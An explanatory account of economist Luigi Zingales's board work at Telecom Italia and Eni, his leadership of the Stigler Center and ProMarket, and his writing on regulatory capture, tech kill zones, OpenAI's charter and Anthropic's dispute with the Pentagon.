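Blitz Quotidiano reported that Zingales had spoken out against the Telecom board's decision not to sue the company's former managers. This is his best-documented act at the company. At the 2011 meeting, Galateri answered that a board could not judge its choices by their popularity. Bernabè said it was time to stop spending energy on lawsuits about the past with uncertain outcomes.

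Both men had reasonable arguments. A lawsuit against former managers takes years, and even a company that wins may recover little. Telecom had also commissioned an internal review from the accountants Deloitte and was seeking some money back without suing the managers. Bernabè told shareholders that Telecom had paid for some activities carried out solely in the interest of Pirelli, the tyre maker that had been Olimpia's main owner, and had asked the real beneficiaries to refund the cost. If he was right, those payments were a clear example of a private benefit of control.

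That is also the best argument for Zingales's side. Executives are less likely to let a company's owner charge it for personal expenses if they expect a later board to sue them. Refunds alone deter nobody, because someone who only has to return the money if caught loses nothing by trying.

### The attempt to remove the board

In December 2013 Fossati, who got no seat in the 2011 vote, asked shareholders to dismiss the whole board, which still included Zingales. According to a Reuters report in Gulf Times, he feared that Telefónica would force a hasty sale of Telecom's Brazilian business, TIM Brasil, which competed with Telefónica's own company there. Telefónica owned 66 percent of Telco, which owned 22.4 percent of Telecom, so it would have borne only about 15 cents of every euro Telecom lost on a bad sale. Telecom's new chief executive, Marco Patuano, denied that Telefónica governed the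 board. Telefónica's two representatives had resigned from the board a week before the vote.

Shareholders representing 54.26 percent of the capital took part in the vote on 20 December. According to FIRSTonline, an Italian business site, 50.35 percent voted against removal, 42.3 percent voted for it and 7.4 percent abstained. Telco held about 41 percent of the shares at the meeting. If Telco voted them all against removal, the holders of roughly seven in ten of the other shares voted to remove the board. Shareholders also rejected Telco's two nominees for empty seats.

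Four months later, on 16 April 2014, the funds' slate beat Telco's with 50.28 percent of the votes, but Telco's candidates took ten of the 13 board seats. Telecom Italia's *Giuseppe Recchi appointed Chairman* (2014) reports that the funds' slate had three names, so they got three seats. Telco got three from its own slate, and the meeting filled the other seven by majority vote with people Telco had proposed. FIRSTonline still presented the result as the birth of a Telecom that no single shareholder owned.

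Ten of the 13 new directors counted as independent, including seven of Telco's, compared with five of 15 in 2008. An analyst had predicted after the December vote that Telco would need an independent-looking list to win over other investors, and this seems to be what happened.

Zingales left the board that day because he could not stand again with the same status. In his farewell speech he called Bernabè's severance pay an outrage. Bernabè had become chairman in 2011 and had since left the company. Zingales also said that an issue of convertible bonds had caused problems, but that overall he was leaving Telecom better than he had found it seven years earlier. The share price, however, had fallen by 70 percent since Telco took control.

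Zingales's attack on the severance pay is telling because the board had put him on its pay committee in 2008. That role brought him as close to such decisions as an outside director can get, yet he still ended up protesting against one from the stage of a shareholders' meeting.

### Fourteen months at Eni

Zingales joined Eni's board in the spring of 2014, just after he left Telecom. He sat on the Nomination Committee and the Control and Risk Committee, which helps the board check how the company guards against losses and misconduct. He resigned on 2 July 2015, the same month he took over the Stigler Center in Chicago.

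Eni's *Luigi Zingales resigns from the Board of Directors* (2015) includes his full resignation letter. In the letter, he wrote that he was resigning because of "irreconcilable differences of opinion on the role of the Board of Directors" in managing the company, but did not mention a specific decision, colleague or contract. He asked Eni to publish this reason with the news, wished the company success and praised its employees' dedication.

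The letter doesn't mention Eni's dealings in Nigeria, which were already under investigation, so they cannot be assumed to be the reason he left. In 2011 Eni and Shell had bought the rights to an offshore oilfield known as OPL 245 for $1.3 billion. Milan prosecutors alleged that the companies knew most of the money would go to middlemen and bribes. Both companies denied this.

Zingales later told Reuters that he and another independent director, Karina Litvack, had been critical of how Eni handled the Nigerian case, particularly its oversight of a broker involved in the deal (the report appears in Engineering News as *Italy widens probe into alleged obstruction in Nigeria graft case*). Court records show that both directors testified that Eni had lacked proper anti-corruption controls. Neither said that the chief executive, Claudio Descalzi, had known of or taken part in any corruption.

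Eni's lawyers denied in court that its controls were inadequate, and the company said they were effective at the time of the purchase and afterwards. It added that it did not consider Zingales's statements "a reasonable proxy" for judging its conduct over the oilfield.

The Milan court acquitted all the defendants on 17 March 2021, including Eni, Descalzi and his predecessor Paolo Scaroni. The acquittals became final on 19 July 2022, when the appeal prosecutor dropped the challenge. Eni regards the verdict as confirmation that it acted rightly. The verdict removes the most serious reason for thinking that the controls had failed, but it doesn't settle the narrower disagreement between Eni and its former director. The judges had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime, and a company can have poor controls without anyone exploiting them.

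### The anonymous complaints

While the Nigerian case was still under investigation, anonymous complaints accused Zingales and Litvack of defaming Descalzi by implicating him in corruption. A Milan judge dismissed the complaints in September 2017.

Milan prosecutors then investigated where the complaints had come from. By 2019, according to Reuters, they were examining whether Massimo Mantovani, Eni's former head of legal affairs, had directed a plan to discredit the two directors, and whether Piero Amara, a lawyer who had advised Eni, had passed false complaints to prosecutors in southern Italy. Mantovani denied wrongdoing, and Amara's lawyer said the prosecutors had misunderstood his client's role. Eni said it knew of no attempt to obstruct justice and would be a victim of any that had occurred.

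The theory had changed by the time the case came to trial in 2024. Il Post's *Come si è concluso il processo sul finto complotto dentro Eni* (2026) sets out the later version. Anonymous complaints to prosecutors in Trani and Siracusa had described a plot by Eni managers and directors against Descalzi. The Milan prosecutors argued that Amara and Vincenzo Armanna, a former Eni manager in Nigeria, had invented the plot to influence the corruption trials. Amara and Armanna blamed the invention on Descalzi and his deputy, Claudio Granata, but the prosecutors concluded that Eni's executives had not known of the plan and that Amara and Armanna had acted for their own advantage. They charged the pair with criminal association (organising with others to commit crimes) and calumny (accusing somebody of a crime while knowing that he is innocent). Il Post describes calumny against Descalzi and Granata,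 not against Zingales and Litvack.

The prosecutors asked for sentences of six years and four months. On 3 December 2026 the court acquitted both men of criminal association, finding that the alleged act did not take place.

Press reports disagree about the remaining charges. Il Post wrote that the calumny charges and some others were time-barred, meaning that too many years had passed for a conviction. *Complotto Eni, assolto l'avvocato Pietro Amara* (Vella, 2026) reported that only one count of calumny was time-barred, and *Falso complotto Eni* (Il Fatto Quotidiano, 2026) also refers to a single episode. The narrower version is more likely because two of the three reports support it, but the court's written reasons, due within 30 days of the verdict, will be more reliable than the press reports. The difference matters to the defendants because a time-barred charge ends without a finding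 of innocence.

Vella lists Mantovani among the other defendants whom the court acquitted. This is consistent with Il Fatto Quotidiano, which reports that the court convicted only the businessman Francesco Mazzagatti, for laundering the proceeds of his own crime. Il Post describes Mazzagatti's case as a separate matter that happened to be part of the same trial.

A judge dismissed the complaints against Zingales nine years before this verdict, and the verdict does not revive them. No court has established who, if anyone, organised a campaign against him.

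### What an outsider on the board can do

An outside director rarely wins a vote that the controlling owner cares about. At Telecom the funds had one seat out of 15 during Zingales's second term and three during his third, so he could embarrass the majority by voting against it but could not block its decisions. But his dissent over the lawsuits forced the chairman to defend the decision to shareholders.

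Resigning attracts more attention, but the director also loses more. Zingales's reason appeared in a company announcement that every investor could read, but it was too general for them to tell which side was right. He also gave up his access to Eni's papers and his place on the committee that oversaw its controls. Within four weeks the board itself had filled his seat. Eni (2015) explains that the board considered the new director, the banker Alessandro Profumo, independent even though his wife worked for the group, because her employer was a foundation separate from Eni itself and because of his reputation. The decision may have been sound, but the board was judging the independence of someone who would oversee its own members.

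Telecom's board changed most when its shareholders threatened to dismiss it, which suggests that an outside director's influence depends largely on how many investors will vote with him. Public records show only part of that influence. They include Zingales's disputes partly because he lost them, but they would not show a director privately persuading a chairman to drop a bad contract.

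## The Stigler Center, ProMarket and technology firms

In July 2015, the month he left Eni's board, Zingales became director of the Stigler Center at Chicago's business school. According to Chicago Booth, he set out to refocus the center on regulatory capture and other ways special interests distort capitalism. Eight months later he started its online publication, ProMarket. The center's *Meet Our Team* page still listed him as faculty director in late November 2026, with Rajan on the faculty advisory board.

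### What regulatory capture means

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it exists to regulate. The idea goes back to a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler, although he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter on the article. Stigler and Claire Friedland had studied electric utilities and found no evidence that regulation lowered consumer prices (ProMarket, 2022). In the passage reprinted in *Quote of the Day* (2018), Stigler reasons that a state can help or hurt any industry because it can forbid, compel, tax and pay, and that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" for its own benefit.

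Suppose taxi owners persuade a city to limit the number of licences, on grounds of safety. Each passenger pays a little more and hardly notices, while each owner gains a lot. The owners don't have to bribe anyone. Unlike a bribed official, who knows he is breaking the law, a captured official may be honest. He gets his figures from the industry, hears from its lawyers every week and almost never from passengers, and may hope to work in the industry one day.

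Honest error involves no corruption either, but honest mistakes should hurt the industry about as often as they help it, while mistakes under capture keep favouring it. Capture is hard to prove, because a good rule can also help the firms it covers. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses of Stigler's article. The electricity study illustrates the problem, because it suggests that regulation failed consumers, but not that the utilities had acquired that regulation.

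### A publication for a cause without a lobby

ProMarket launched on 12 March 2016, according to ProMarket (2020). In his presidential address, Zingales had left open who would lobby for competitive markets. He partly answered this in his launch post, quoted in *The Stigler Center at the University of Chicago now has a blog* (2016), where he argued that media outlets can weaken vested interests by showing the public what their privileges cost. According to its "About" page, the blog is called ProMarket rather than ProBusiness because Zingales distinguishes between favouring markets and favouring business.

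ProMarket has a small audience for a publication meant to educate the general public. Its *Factsheet* (2023) reports three to five articles a week and about 35,000 visitors a month, many of them academics, policymakers and journalists. ProMarket probably has more influence through these readers than through voters. Its contributors have included Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, one of America's two competition authorities. Andy Shi is the managing editor and sits on the editorial board with Zingales, Filippo Lancieri, Guy Rolnik and the journalist Bethany McLean.

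ProMarket's *Write For Us* requires authors to name every interested party that has given them significant money in the past three years, and to disclose favours such as access to data. They must also name their employer's five largest funders and any interested parties that fund it. The rules extend to spouses and partners. In the one exception to signed work, ProMarket's *Pro-Market Policy* lets current and former insiders write anonymously in "The Insider Column" so that they can speak without fear of retaliation. The editorial board vouches for them, but readers cannot check their conflicts of interest.

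The Center's money comes mainly from a business school endowment, according to ProMarket (2025), which also disclosed a $10,000 grant from the Knight Foundation for that year's antitrust conference. An endowment gives some protection from donors' influence because nobody has to renew it each year.

In January 2018 Zingales also launched Capitalisn't, a podcast about what is and isn't working in capitalism. His first co-host was the economist Kate Waldock, and McLean took over later. The same month he invited Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, to debate on campus. More than a hundred professors objected to giving Bannon a platform. Zingales argued that a university should confront ideas that had won over so many voters, but the debate never took place.

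### Economists can be captured too

Zingales had already applied the idea of capture to his own profession in "Preventing Economists' Capture", an essay he wrote while a director of Telecom Italia. He argued that economists face much the same pressures as regulators. They need data that companies control, and they can earn money as consultants, expert witnesses and board members. An economist who annoys an industry may lose this access and income without ever being threatened.

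As evidence, Zingales looked at widely read papers on executive pay and found that those without a business school author were less likely to defend its level. This fits his argument but does not prove it, because economists who admire business may be more likely to join business schools. He wanted more data to be public so that researchers would depend less on the goodwill of the companies they study. His argument also applies to him, as a business school professor whom a large company was paying to sit on its board. He returned to the subject in 2025 with five co-authors in "The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas", which examines how conflicts of interest affect readers' trust in research.

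### From concentration to digital platforms

The Center's early work under Zingales examined concentration across the whole economy, the subject of a three-day conference that ProMarket announced as the first of its kind. The Center then turned to digital platforms, which are online services, such as search engines and social networks, that connect groups of users and often become more valuable as more people join.

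In a September 2019 report, the Center's Committee on Digital Platforms argued that digital platform markets tend to end up with one winner because users attract more users, their data improve the service, and serving one more person costs almost nothing. A latecomer with a better product may therefore never catch up. The committee wanted stricter review of mergers by dominant platforms and a specialised regulator, the Digital Authority, which could require platforms to work with rival services. To support journalism, it proposed vouchers that each adult could use to direct public money to news outlets.

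Among the sceptics, Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer argued in 2021 that theories of harm in digital markets were often alarmist. Stigler's theory suggests a different objection, that a regulator is prone to capture when it deals with a handful of very rich firms and depends on them for technical knowledge. In 2015 Zingales preferred simple laws and private lawsuits for this reason. The committee's proposal relies on the kind of agency he had warned against, but it may still be right, since a law cannot specify in advance how two messaging services should connect.

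### How a kill zone works

In *Kill Zone*, Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales (2020) argued that the prospect of a dominant platform buying start-ups around it can deter investment in them, even though investors usually like the prospect of selling to a large company because it lets them cash in. A kill zone is the area around such a platform where start-ups struggle to raise money because the platform may buy or crush them.

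Suppose a start-up builds a better social network. An early user who moves to it loses time and contacts worth 10 to her, and gets better features worth 4 a year. If she expects the start-up to stay independent for five years, she gains 20 from the features, so she moves. But if she expects the dominant platform to buy it after a year and add the features to its own service, she waits, because moving would give her only one extra year of the features, worth 4.

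When many users wait to join, the start-up is worth less. Its founders can turn down a low offer only if the company would do well on its own, and a social network with few users would not. For example, a company might be worth 50 on its own with early users and 15 without them. If those users wait, a platform that bargains well can buy it for little more than 15. If building the company costs 20, investors who foresee this will not fund it.

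Zingales, Kamepalli and Rajan stress that the kill zone can appear without any traditional anti-competitive conduct. The platform doesn't have to copy the start-up's product or cut prices to drive it out. This is a problem for competition law, which mostly targets such conduct.

The first step is the weakest, because few people choose a social network by estimating when someone will buy it. The argument is more convincing in the version that Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales issued through the National Bureau of Economic Research, in which app designers are the ones who wait. Adapting an app to a new platform costs a firm enough money that it has good reason to consider how long the platform will last. Fewer apps then attract fewer customers, and the price falls as before.

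For evidence, the three economists tracked venture capital, the money specialised investors put into young companies, after each of nine start-up purchases by Google or Facebook. Investment in the same product area fell by more than 40 percent on average over the next three years, according to Chicago Booth's *How Tech Giants Create Kill Zones*. After purchases by other companies, it grew by more than 40 percent.

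The contrast is striking, but it rests on only nine purchases. Google and Facebook may also have bought when a field was near its peak, in which case investment would have fallen anyway. The figures don't show that anybody waited to switch, and investors might have left simply because they expected a start-up owned by Google to win.

*Monopoly Myths* (2020), by the Washington think tank ITIF, disputes the idea of kill zones, which a congressional subcommittee had taken up from venture capitalists. The most direct evidence against the kill zone paper comes from Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer, who studied hundreds of acquisitions by the big platforms and found in 2022 that venture funding in the same field rose for a while afterwards. But other researchers followed 742 product markets from 2003 to 2021 and found that both funding and the entry of new firms fell. The result seems to depend on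 how one defines a market and how long one follows it, so the kill zone remains a plausible but unproven hypothesis.

### Is AI an oligopoly?

In late 2023, soon after OpenAI fired and rehired its chief executive, Sam Altman, Zingales argued on his podcast that AI was an oligopoly, a market that a few firms dominate. In a competitive market, he said, OpenAI would not have needed $13 billion from Microsoft, and it could easily have replaced the employees who threatened to follow Altman. His guest, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, called the market a "free-for-all". He said that the cost of building models was falling, that free models were getting very good, and that the leading companies had a financial interest in seeming to be the only ones that mattered.

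Neither of Zingales's reasons was strong. An industry can need a lot of capital and still have many competitors, and if skilled people are scarce, they have more power than their employer. He said "I was wrong" when he replayed the interview in the Capitalisn't episode *Can AI Even Be Regulated?* (2025), just after the Chinese company DeepSeek claimed to match OpenAI's model at a fraction of the cost.

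He may have conceded too much. McLean agreed that Mullainathan seemed to have been right, but asked whether the newcomers, who were building on OpenAI's work, could overtake it or only follow it. If they can only follow, many firms could sell models nearly as good as the best while very few firms lead. Zingales did not mention the kill-zone paper in either conversation, although it is about whether newcomers can raise money.

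Zingales also discussed capture, saying that AI specialists will be too optimistic about AI even if nobody pays them to be, because people rarely spend years mastering a field in order to stop it. He doubted that the government had the expertise to oversee AI without being "completely captured by the techno-optimists." His essay on economists makes a similar argument, but he did not cite it.

His remedy, part of which he took from Mullainathan, was to make those who use AI liable for the harm it does. A doctor who lets a machine read X-rays would be liable for the cases it misses. Public agencies would test AI products, as they crash-test cars, so that victims could prove their claims. He expected technology magnates to lobby for an exemption like the one American law gave internet companies in 1996.

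McLean objected that AI has so many uses that testing it might take thousands of agencies, and that nobody could sue over the loss of jobs across whole communities. Zingales answered that many product-safety agencies already exist and need better skills, and he conceded that liability would at most slow the job losses. His point about optimists is also a problem for this plan, because the agencies would have to hire testers from among the same specialists.

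### OpenAI and its charter

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled, and capped the earliest investors' returns at 100 times their money. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued in 2024, claiming that the company had abandoned its mission.

On 5 March, Zingales (2024) sided with Musk in *Why Musk Is Right About OpenAI*. He wrote that if Musk had donated a $50 million building for the free education of orphans, and the charity had opened an expensive nursery for the rich in it, nobody would doubt that Musk had been wronged. He argued that donors will stop giving if they cannot trust a charity's promises, and that founders could learn to raise their first money as tax-deductible donations and turn commercial later, at the taxpayer's expense.

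Zingales did not think the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may pursue a social goal as well as profit, would solve the problem. He argued that nobody can make directors pursue the social goal, because courts rarely second-guess a board's business decisions. The form therefore works only while a founder who believes in the goal stays in charge.

Zingales wrote that he was speaking as an economist, and he cited none of his research, books or board seats. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* does draw on his work, applying the term "amoral drift" to OpenAI. Zingales and Oliver Hart, his former thesis adviser, use the term for the way market pressure wears down a company's social mission.

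Eleven days later Tallarita (2024), in *Who Will Enforce AI’s Social Purpose?*, also in ProMarket, was more doubtful about Musk's case than Zingales was. Tallarita thought it unclear whether the "founding agreement" was a contract, and wrote that the promise to share technology "when applicable" let the board decide when it applied. Zingales had admitted that the wording was vague. They differed more over who should enforce such promises. Zingales looked to the state attorney general, while Tallarita thought attorneys general were too busy and understaffed, and wanted AI companies to give outsiders the power and an incentive to act. Zingales had proposed something similar for subsidies in 2012, when he wanted to reward citizens who sued, but he did not suggest it here.

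OpenAI later planned to become a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. In Capitalisn't's *Profit or Purpose?* (April 2025), Zingales asked why investors who could already earn 100 times their money needed this change. He reasoned that the nonprofit's control would cost them money only when a plan was both very profitable and bad for humanity, which is when that control was most needed. The argument is clever but incomplete, because investors may also fear a board that makes mistakes, as many of them thought it had when it fired Altman.

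He wanted California's attorney general to dismiss the nonprofit's directors, make them pay the legal costs themselves and appoint people who would take the risks of AI seriously. If OpenAI could ignore its purpose, he said, all corporate charters were "just pieces of paper." McLean thought the case too unusual to set a precedent, since charities almost never have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. She also doubted that holding OpenAI to its charter would achieve much when other companies would build the same technology anyway.

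Zingales imagined himself on the nonprofit's board and asked his guest, Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, what would happen to him if he breached his duty. She said that directors probably had insurance, and he concluded "basically nothing." He did not mention his own eight years on the boards of Telecom Italia and Eni.

Musk lost the suit in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge would have dismissed the case herself, and that OpenAI had by then become a public benefit corporation. Zingales had declined to predict whether the suit would succeed, so the verdict does not refute him. Feltri argues in *OpenAI, why Musk was right but wrong* that the trial strengthened Musk's point about the gap between OpenAI's promises and its conduct. Feltri is not a detached observer, because he sits on ProMarket's advisory board.

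### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Zingales (2026) defended another AI company, Anthropic, against the American government in *Trump's Attack on Capitalism*, published on 4 March 2026. By his account, Anthropic had supplied its model Claude to the Pentagon under a contract that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration then demanded the model without these limits, and Anthropic refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that earlier governments had used only for firms from hostile countries, and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

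Zingales accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but he objected that it had used its position as a monopsony, the only buyer in its market, to punish a company for saying no. If it really needed Claude without limits, he wrote, it could have used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production.

The administration's demand rests on the opposite view, that the government should decide how its armed forces use what they buy. A supplier that can rule out certain uses is arguably a risk to a military that depends on it, which is a good reason to buy from another supplier. The case for also barring every contractor from using Claude depends on how closely the contractors' own software is tied to defence work, which Zingales did not discuss.

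He also overstated his case. He called this the most serious attack on companies' freedom in American history, but in 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills. He wrote that Anthropic's executives would breach their duty to shareholders if they gave up the restrictions. Two years earlier he had argued that the law does not hold the directors of a public benefit corporation to its social goal, and had named Anthropic as an example of such a company.

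The article accuses the administration of "crony capitalism" and of not being "pro-market", terms from his 2012 book, but it does not cite the book, his research or his time as a director.
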